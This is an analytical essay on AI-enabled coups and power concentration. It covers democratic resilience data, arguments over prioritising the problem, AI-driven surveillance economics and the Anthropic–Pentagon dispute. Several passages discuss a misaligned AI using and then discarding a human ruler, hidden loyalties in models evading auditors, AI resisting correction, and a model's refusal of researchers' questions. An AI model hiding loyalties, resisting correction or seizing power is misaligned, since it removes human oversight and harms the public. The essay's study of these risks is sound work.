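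A third factor could also explain the pattern. Several large studies found that presidential democracies survive less often than parliamentary ones, and some scholars advised countries to choose the parliamentary system. Critics replied that countries with a history of military rule or instability had been more likely to adopt presidential systems. If they are right, changing the constitution would do little to help democracy survive. Giving courts more formal power might also do little if democracies were protected by a political culture in which leaders obeyed judges.

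Even if a factor does make democracies more resilient, a government may be unable to change it. For example, a government can't give itself a long democratic history or choose its neighbours. Croissant and Lott leave the mechanisms that connect capacity with outcomes for later research, so their index is better for identifying vulnerable countries than for deciding what a government should change.

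AI raises a further difficulty, because all the cases in these studies come from a world in which rulers relied on people. Boese and colleagues give reasons why wealth, democratic experience and neighbours might protect a democracy, but AI might change any of these reasons.

| Protective factor | Why it might work | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial constraints | Courts can block a leader's attempts to remove other checks | Rulings matter less if a leader's AI systems don't obey them |
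| Strong democratic past | Citizens and officials have democratic habits | Officials' habits matter less if AI replaces the officials |
| Wealth | People with a good quality of life prefer the existing order | A country could grow richer while many people lose their jobs |
| Democratic neighbours | Countries tend to move toward the regional norm | AI could weaken several neighbours at the same time |

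The findings apply best when a leader uses AI but still needs officials and soldiers, as the institutional argument assumes. If such a leader uses AI agents to harass opponents or flood the internet with propaganda, the threat resembles the backsliding in the data, and independent courts should help for the same reasons as before. The data provide very little guidance about a coup with an automated army.

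Croissant and Lott also describe capacity as relative to the stress a country faces, and expect decline or breakdown when stress far exceeds capacity. Their data can show that Finland has coped well with this century's pressures so far, but not how much more it could withstand. Repairing institutions would also not remove the need for technical safeguards, because a court can restrain a government that runs on AI only if the AI systems obey the court's rulings.

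## The case against making it an AI safety priority

80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration "among the most pressing problems in the world". But it thinks most people should for now bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because thinking about the problem is still at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. It especially wants people at AI companies and in AI governance to be aware of the risk, because their policies and products may affect it by accident. However, it thinks working on the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option for anyone well placed to do so. Critics give the subject a lower priority than this for several reasons.

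### Power may stay distributed by default

Power is far from extremely concentrated today. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 percent. To outgrow the rest of the world combined, a country or company would have to start with more than half of world GDP and give up some of the gains from trade. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading and not worry that an internal faction might later copy the strategy.

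A developer could reach the starting position by monopolising AI that replaces human workers. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half its GDP, and 80,000 Hours thinks a similar share might eventually go to AI. But one developer would receive most of that money only if it had no serious competitors.

Such a monopoly might never form. There may be a low limit to how good AI can get at the skills that matter most for gaining power, such as persuasion or AI research. If automated AI research speeds up progress only a little, other developers could catch up with the leader. Developers might also rely less on expensive initial training and more on giving a finished model extra computing time for each task, which would let more companies compete. And the people who hold power in democracies now, including voters, civil society and the media, would try very hard to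 keep it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. That would give institutions time to adapt. They also expect people to stay in control, partly because a growing share of human work would be supervising AI.

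Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless centre their policy advice on resilience. They want society to prepare for shocks it cannot predict, including by protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would itself concentrate power. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to prioritise preventing coups by automated armies, but good reason to support the institutional work described in the previous section.

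Events in 2026 have weakened the idea that AI's abilities will level off before they become dangerous. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, by the forum user callumzc, argues that the model makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because plotters would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption. But a dangerous model does not give its developer a lasting lead, and power could stay distributed if several competitors soon had equally capable models.

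80,000 Hours mainly replies that AI progress could be too fast for institutions to adapt. Voters and the media can also defend their power only if they can tell what is happening. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed, and does not give a probability. It does cite a forecast for one of the conditions, in which forecasters on the website Metaculus saw a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. One such weapon is much less than an automated army, so the forecast suggests that the military routes to a coup are probably more than a few years away, but it provides little evidence about the routes that don't need an army.

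### Loss of control over AI may matter more

Researchers who think misalignment is likely see little point in working on human coups first, because a misaligned AI that helped someone seize power could keep that power for itself. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that effective altruism, a movement he helped found to work out where time and money do the most good, should take on human power concentration. He concedes that his case may look very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, but adds that several people who think a takeover is much more likely than he does still agree with him to some degree.

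Even after a successful coup, AI might not be under human control. In the LessWrong discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter suggested that misaligned AI might find a human leader useful for a while, for example in dealing with other countries, and discard him once it had gathered more power. The leader would believe he was in charge throughout. Another participant replied that whether a human or the AI had taken over was then partly a matter of definition. The race with other countries might also continue after the coup, which would maintain the pressure to deploy AI that nobody fully understands.

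Solving alignment would not solve the problem of coups, because AI that reliably does what its controller wants is what a plotter needs. One commenter therefore proposed training AI to have its own idea of what it should be used for, so that it would resist misuse. Developers would then never need to build a "helpful-only" model, which follows any instruction. Another commenter objected that such values might be irreversible, leaving people unable to correct them if they turned out to be terrible for the world. But if people can always redirect an AI, whoever controls it can misuse it. This tension is a strong reason to work on alignment and coup prevention together.

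Research on democratic resilience may also be useful to people who care mainly about misalignment. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments might refuse to slow AI development to prevent misalignment, because they lack strong evidence of the risk, but agree to slow it to prevent coups. A slowdown would reduce both risks.

The priority also depends on how bad rule by a few people would be. 80,000 Hours mentions three reasons why it might be tolerable:

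- AI could create so much wealth that most people live better than the richest do today, if the rulers allow it.
- Rulers whose position was completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone.
- The people who ended up in power might genuinely want to improve the world, perhaps having taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

80,000 Hours does not find these reasons particularly compelling. It thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that nothing would stop secure rulers from abandoning their good intentions. Even a benevolent ruler might impose the moral blind spots of the time on later generations. But 80,000 Hours also says its specific arguments about the harm seem less robust than the common-sense view that a handful of people should not decide the future. Someone who cares only about welfare, not political equality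 for its own sake, will probably rank a human takeover well below an AI takeover as a concern.

### Democracy already has many defenders

Effective altruists were debating democracy as a cause before AI-enabled coups became a subject of research. In *Democracy promotion as an EA cause area*, Schonfeld (2020) made what he believed was the first such case, arguing that democracy reduces poverty, promotes peace and public health, and lowers the risk of global catastrophe. By June 2022, 80,000 Hours rated the subject a "potential highest priority", meaning it might rank near the top after closer study, according to the EA Forum's *Safeguarding liberal democracy*.

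The usual objection is that democracy is already a very popular cause. In *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?*, Alene writes that she regularly sees large pro-democracy protests within a few blocks of her US home, and that many of her former classmates work on promoting democracy. Hardly anyone works to help farmed animals. She worries that effective altruists will abandon a neglected cause for one of the least neglected she can imagine.

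The commenter Matrice replied that no other cause could make progress if every major power became a repressive autocracy. Tobias Häberli answered that food, water and the internet are also preconditions for doing good, and nobody concludes that they should all be top priorities. He thought losing democracy would be very bad, but about as bad as it would have been ten years earlier, so the question was how much more likely it had become. This assumes that effective altruists were right to give the risk little attention ten years ago. He also doubted that many easy ways to stabilise democracies remained untried after centuries of interest in the subject. He made a partial exception for the United States, where he thought progress might currently be easier and where companies will probably build most advanced AI.

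Crowding varies even within American politics. In the discussion under *Averting autocracy in the United States of America*, one person argued that effective altruists could make little difference because so many powerful, well-funded groups were already trying to influence US politics. Another agreed about the 2024 election but was less convinced that the argument applied to the longer, less eye-catching work that followed.

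An outsider could also improve how others spend their money. Kes, another commenter on Alene's post, compared democracy with climate change, a crowded cause. The charity evaluator Giving Green has directed $56 million to climate work, and Kes thought most of it came from donors outside effective altruism. Evelyn H. (2026) takes a similar view in *How To Safeguard Democracy*, accepting that countless groups defend democracy but saying that activists often have to rely on intuition because little connects their work with political science research. She thinks effective altruists should fill that gap.

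### What donors know about what works

Filling the gap has proved difficult. Power for Democracies, which evaluates civil society organisations for donors, spent nine months on its first recommendations. Its research director, Samy Sekar, describes the process in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities* (2026). Her team chose seven priority countries and scanned the research on about 35 tactics. For each country, it interviewed around five experts and worked out how specific tactics might counter the threats there. Two researchers independently scored each organisation. Midway through, the team effectively paused its work on Hungary because new legislation there threatened to restrict foreign funding.

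The team found reasonable evidence for nonviolent civil resistance, strategic litigation, and campaigns for legal and judicial reform. The evidence for training journalists and for involving citizens in decisions was weaker. For many other tactics, researchers had measured only short-term effects, such as a change in attitudes, or nothing at all. Sekar therefore thinks the evidence supports few precise claims about what works against authoritarianism. She expects the most benefit from comparing organisations, which differ widely in the quality of their plans and leadership, but says it is still unclear how much this improves on donors' own judgement.

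Donors have contributed to the shortage of evidence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Which Pro-Democracy Initiatives Work?* observes that much of the research donors fund consists of surveys showing how serious the problem is, which it compares to counting infections without testing treatments.

Donors may also be unable to affect some of the strongest influences on democracy. A comment on Schonfeld's post, *Questions about the neglectedness and tractability of this area*, cites research by Scott Abramson and Sergio Montero, who found that autocracies are more likely to become democratic when democracies' economies are growing faster than those of autocracies. The best way to promote democracy might then be economic growth in existing democracies, which a small movement cannot noticeably change.

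These objections apply mainly to democracy work in general. Only a few dozen people work on AI-enabled power concentration, so that area is not crowded. But it is even harder to evaluate than general democracy work, because nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup and researchers have no past cases to learn from about which defences work. Some narrower tasks are easier to test. For instance, researchers can train a hidden loyalty into a model and see whether auditors find it.

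MacAskill lists AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and "democracy preservation" as separate causes, and considers all of them unusually neglected. This seems to contradict Häberli, who called preserving democracy one of the least neglected causes. They probably differ because MacAskill counts only people preparing for a world with very advanced AI, while Häberli counts everyone who defends democracy.

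A neglected field may still be unable to use much more money. MacAskill considers this the main reason for caution, because these areas have few organisations and fellowships like those that make it easy to start working on AI safety. He expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch later, and 80,000 Hours gives similar advice.

The work could also be futile. 80,000 Hours says that if one developer gained exclusive access to vastly superior AI, that developer would arguably decide what happened next. Extra effort therefore matters most if the pressures toward concentration of power are too strong for existing institutions but weak enough for new safeguards to contain. 80,000 Hours responds that nobody yet knows how strong the pressures will be.

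### The work may look partisan

AI safety organisations need governments to pass laws, test AI systems and take their warnings seriously. But in the United States, the debate about democratic backsliding is largely about the sitting president. An organisation that warns of executive coups may seem to be accusing him, and his officials might then also ignore what it says about misaligned AI. Some effective altruists argue that openly opposing Donald Trump in 2024 would have made it harder to work with his administration after he won.

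Even neutral-sounding work can become partisan. Power for Democracies recommends Freedom2Vote, which tries to raise voter turnout in the United States. A commenter on Sekar's post asked how this would counter authoritarianism, since people who rarely vote had been among Trump's strongest supporters. One can defend higher turnout as good in itself, but judging a turnout campaign by which candidates it helps is partisan.

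The subject can also divide a movement internally. One reader strongly downvoted *The real threat to American democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, because they wanted to keep that kind of content off the site. The author promised to make it less partisan, but insisted that people of any party should acknowledge attacks on liberal democracy. Evelyn H. warns that scientific standards often decline as groups polarise, and that excluding people with other political views would make effective altruists worse at finding the truth. She suggests that they defend democracy, pluralism and basic rights, but stay neutral on more disputed questions.

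MacAskill is less worried about controversy. He thinks effective altruism will be controversial whatever it does, so further controversy does it less harm. That may be true of a movement's public image, but it offers little reassurance to an AI safety institute whose influence depends on the trust of particular officials.

The objection is much stronger against campaigns about a particular leader than against safeguards that apply to everyone. Audits for secret loyalties, for example, protect a president from an AI company as well as citizens from a president. Longview's refusal to fund partisan or electoral work reduces the danger further. No one has shown how much access AI safety groups have lost, or would lose, by working on the subject, so any estimate is a matter of judgement.

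### It may backfire

Publicity about power grabs could reach the people most likely to attempt one. 80,000 Hours says that detailed research could give them ideas, and that those who expect to gain from concentrated power could organise against safeguards. It also worries, as some readers of Forethought's report did, that warnings could lead people to seize power before others do.

A safeguard can also shift power to someone equally dangerous. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but could make it easier for officials to do so. Whether such oversight is an improvement depends on who controls the officials.

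80,000 Hours calls the field "a bit of a minefield" and recommends work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed descriptions of how a power grab might happen. Like Davidson, it prefers less adversarial language, and it considers "power concentration" a safer term than "power grabs". Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups does not fit this advice very well because much of it describes routes to a coup, though it also proposes safeguards.

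Describing the routes may still have been worth the risk. Heads of state and AI executives have capable advisers and could probably work out the general idea themselves, whereas legislators, auditors and junior staff are less likely to recognise a danger nobody has explained to them. This argument is weaker for technical details that a plotter might not discover alone, such as how to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors.

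### A hypothetical comparison

For a small increase in spending, one can combine a cause's scale, neglectedness and tractability like this:

- scale = chance of the bad outcome × how bad it would be
- value of an extra $1 million = scale × share of the problem solved by doubling spending ÷ current yearly spending in millions of dollars

All the figures below are invented. Badness is measured on a scale where an AI takeover scores 100, and the last column is in thousandths of a point.

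| Problem | Chance | Badness | Solved by doubling spending | Current spending | Value of an extra $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 100 | 5% | $400M | 1.25 |
| AI-enabled power concentration | 10% | 50 | 2% | $20M | 5 |
| Democratic breakdown without advanced AI | 20% | 5 | 5% | $5,000M | 0.01 |

On these figures, an extra $1 million does four times as much good against AI-enabled power concentration as against AI takeover, mostly because so little is spent on power concentration. It does far less good in general democracy work because that field is so crowded. The next table changes one input at a time to reflect the objections above.

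| Change | Power concentration | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions respond, so the chance of concentration is only 4% | 2 | 1.25 |
| Concentration is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover | 1 | 1.25 |
| The chance of AI takeover is 50% | 5 | 6.25 |
| Doubling spending on concentration solves only 0.5% of the problem | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% of projects on concentration backfire, each doing as much harm as a successful one does good | 1 | 1.25 |
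| A tenth of general democracy spending also protects against AI-enabled concentration | 0.19 | 1.25 |

Most of these changes would remove or reverse the advantage of working on power concentration. Overlap between the two problems would favour that work again. A project that helped equally with both, as some audits might, would be worth 6.25 on the original figures.

The largest change comes from counting some general democracy work as protection against AI-enabled concentration of power, which raises the figure for current spending from $20 million to $520 million. 80,000 Hours counts only people who focus on the AI-driven risk, but it acknowledges that governments, lawyers, academics and civil society do a lot to prevent more moderate concentrations of power. If courts and a free press would also stop an AI-enabled power grab, the problem is much less neglected than that count suggests.

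## Whether surveillance and automation free rulers from needing people

The arguments about AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment both assume that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Surveillance could help rulers find opponents before they organise, and automation could let rulers keep governing if people refuse to work for them. There is good evidence that AI makes surveillance cheaper, but far less evidence that it lets anyone rule without human support.

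### How coups and protests depend on cooperation

Davidson's view that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win comes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh, a political scientist, based the book on about 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. In his AXRP interview, Davidson described an example from the book in which plotters gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Some may have agreed beforehand and others may have been noncommittal, but if they all stay silent, each concludes that the rest support the coup.

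A simplified model shows why an officer might join a coup he dislikes. Suppose ending up on the losing side would harm him by *c*, helping the plotters would trouble his conscience by *g*, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*.

- expected cost of joining: (1 − *p*)*c* + *g*
- expected cost of staying loyal: *pc*
- he joins if *p* > ½ + *g*/2*c*

If *c* is 10 and *g* is 2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60 percent chance of succeeding. Unpopular governments stay in power for a similar reason. Soldiers who dislike the government will still arrest protesters if they expect their colleagues to do the same.

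An AI system has no career or life to protect, so the model doesn't apply to it. That helps a plotter who controls how the system behaves, as Davidson and colleagues fear. But the same trait could also make coups harder, since capturing a radio station wouldn't cause an automated army that reliably followed the law to change sides.

The success of protest movements also depends on whether soldiers and officials cooperate with the government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them aimed at overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is partly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people, from a wider range of backgrounds, which makes soldiers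 and officials more likely to side with them. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the army's commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reports in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that 65 percent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. The decline is hard to blame on digital surveillance alone, because the success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to 8 percent, and nonviolent campaigns became smaller. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to the campaigns themselves, which relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and patient organising, though she also thinks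 governments have become better at repression.

The decline began well before governments had language models, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects. The data also omit campaigns that surveillance prevented from starting.

### Why reading the data was the expensive part

Phone networks, websites and cameras have collected data cheaply for decades, but governments needed people to go through it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of roughly 16 million, and even more informants. Language models can now read text, and image recognition can search video for a face, so governments no longer need people for most of this work.

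The size of the saving depends on how often the model is wrong. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the government already has the messages:

- **Volume:** 50 million adults each send 40 messages a day, with 15 words in each. That makes 2 billion messages and 30 billion words.
- **Analysts:** One analyst reads 250 words a minute for six hours, or 90,000 words a day, and costs $100 a day.
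- **Model:** Reading 30 billion words (about 40 billion tokens) at $0.10 per million tokens costs $4,000 a day. Writing a short label for each message costs another $4,000.
- **Errors:** One message in 100,000 is about organising a protest. The model finds 90 percent of these, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.
- **Checking:** An analyst can check one flagged message a minute, or 360 a day.

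| Method | Analysts needed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 333,000 | $33.3 million |
| A model reads everything and people check what it flags | 5,600 | $570,000 |
| A model reads everything and nobody checks | 0 | $8,000 |

Automation makes surveillance of the whole country about 60 times cheaper if people check the results, and about 4,000 times cheaper if they don't. Without those checks, however, fewer than one flagged message in 100 would be about a protest, so the police would mostly be investigating the wrong people. A government that only wanted to frighten everyone might accept that. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, about 600 analysts would be enough to check the results.

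Models can also combine data that reveals little on its own. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a great many people. Encrypting messages would not prevent this, since the records come from companies that already hold the data.

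In all these cases, the government still needs people to act on what it learns. Someone has to make the arrest, hold the prisoner and run the trial.

### What studies of surveillance have found

The most direct evidence on AI comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. They found that in the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

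It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble are more likely to buy the technology. Beraja and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests but which officials can't control. They found that weather conducive to protest had a weaker effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. Those places may also have trained more police or watched activists more closely in other ways. The researchers accounted for differences such as local wealth, and they acknowledge that they couldn't measure the technology's effect on unrest directly.

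Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county introduced one, it spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, and that surveillance lets it arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If so, citizens can lose public services even if the ruler's winning coalition doesn't shrink.

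Xu's finding that security spending rose also suggests that surveillance hasn't replaced the people who carry out repression, since one might expect budgets to fall if it had. But some of the extra money probably paid for equipment, so the number of police officers would be a better measure than the budget.

Other countries are buying the same technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern. The buyers' institutions weakened around the time of the Chinese imports, though a government that was already becoming more repressive would also have had more reason to buy.

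These studies mostly concern cameras and older software, and there is less evidence on language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

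Surveillance has also failed to save governments, or their policies, from large protests. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces didn't open fire. The Stasi knew a lot about the opposition, but this knowledge helped little once the government was unwilling or unable to use force. In November 2022, protests against strict Covid rules spread across Chinese cities full of cameras. The police used phone data to trace some protesters, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks.

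### How democracies have used it

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. But people were still doing much of this work. In a later court case, an official at the Department of Homeland Security testified that his agency had moved analysts from other subjects to look into student protesters. They started with a list of more than 5,000 names and wrote reports on roughly 100 to 200 people. If a model could write such reports, the number of analysts would no longer limit how many people the agency could report on.

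London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for people on a watch list, most of them suspects or people wanted by the courts. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned. These are the force's own figures and count only the errors officers noticed, but they suggest that the technology is accurate enough to find particular people in a crowd. The same cameras could find protest organisers if someone added their faces to the watch list, so citizens' protection depends on the rules about who goes on it.

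In March 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. In June, at least 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, far more than in earlier years. Their turnout shows that a threat to identify everyone can fail when the crowd is too large to punish. However, the marchers faced fines rather than prison, and surveillance backed by harsher penalties might have deterred them.

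### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

If AI replaces officials and soldiers, its developers may be among the few people left who can refuse to take part. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a developer refuses.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

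Amodei argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and remains partly legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions, and that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations. Anthropic later wrote that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use.

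Parnell also denied that the Pentagon wanted to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about the uses themselves. They may also have meant different things by mass surveillance. Anthropic's terms would prohibit an agency from using a model to build a profile of every American from legally purchased location records, but terms allowing "all lawful uses" might permit it.

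On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Different courts reviewed the two designations and reached opposite conclusions.

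| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful (2–1) |
| Does a supplier need a bad motive to count as a risk? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

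In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had given up its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage, because the day after it finalised the designation, one of its senior officials told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

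The Washington court decided a narrower question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 law covers any manipulation of a product that could stop it from working. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

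The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), says the court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the version the military used.

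The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

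### Whether a developer can replace a reluctant soldier

The dispute suggests that one developer's refusal is a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If so, a developer who refuses, like an officer who opposes a coup, achieves little unless others refuse too. Judge Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

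The limits were also weak. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Unlike a soldier deciding whether to refuse an order, the company might therefore not know about a use it would object to.

Refusal still had some effect. The Pentagon couldn't replace Anthropic's products immediately and gave itself up to 180 days to remove them. By August, the government was discussing using the company's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. A government that depended on a single developer would find refusal much harder to overcome.

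There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president, not Anthropic's board, and a company with a veto over the armed forces would itself hold a worrying amount of power. But this is mainly an argument for having Congress set the limits. It doesn't justify letting the executive do whatever existing law doesn't address.

Congress has started to write such limits but hasn't enacted them. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It is part of the Senate's annual defence bill, which Democrats blocked in July in protest at the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense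 Readout*), so the provision may have better prospects then.

### How far armies have automated

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. But a person who approves a strike may not control it. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports on a congressional hearing where Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Someone supervising several systems may have too little time or information to notice that a recommendation is wrong.

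This matters for coups as well as for civilian casualties. People can refuse an unlawful order only if they recognise that it is unlawful, and an operator who approves targets every few seconds on a system's advice has little time to do so. A leader could therefore gain most of the benefits of an obedient automated army while a human remained formally in charge. Counting only the weapons with no human in the loop underestimates how much of its ability to refuse orders the military has lost.

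Oversight of AI within the Pentagon is patchy. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage.

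The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo published on December 3, 2026 calls for establishing it by October 2027, though support in Congress is doubtful. A single command would be a convenient target for someone planning a coup, because whoever controlled it would control much of the country's autonomous force.

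Armies mostly use AI to find targets, process surveillance and guide drones, which is far from being able to hold a country without soldiers. Taking power at home means occupying buildings, controlling crowds and guarding prisoners, usually without destroying the city. That still takes a lot of people, as does maintaining and arming the drones, so soldiers' attitudes remain important for now. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and that Trump has run into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests.

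### How far AI has replaced workers

The second half of the premise is that rulers could withstand strikes because AI would do the strikers' jobs. One of the best early studies, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. It found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours through 2024, and it ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent. But the study ended before AI agents were common, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to 2026.

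Total employment is also a poor measure of whether strikes would still work. A strike threatens a government when it stops something the country can't do without, such as electricity, food deliveries, hospitals or ports. Many jobs in these services involve physical work, which language models can't do. A ruler could probably replace people who work at a computer first, including the officials who process tax records, benefits and police files. A country could therefore lose the officials who might refuse or report an illegal instruction, while its dockworkers could still halt the economy.

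Replacing those officials would matter most in an executive coup, where a leader relies much more on paperwork than on military force. AI agents could plausibly do much of that paperwork well before robots could replace soldiers, so the idea that automation frees rulers from needing people is more plausible for gradual backsliding than for a military coup.

### What would settle the question

No government has lost the cooperation of its security forces or essential workers and stayed in power because machines did their work. Such a case would be the clearest confirmation that surveillance and automation can free rulers from needing people, but waiting for one would be a bad plan because it might then be too late to respond.

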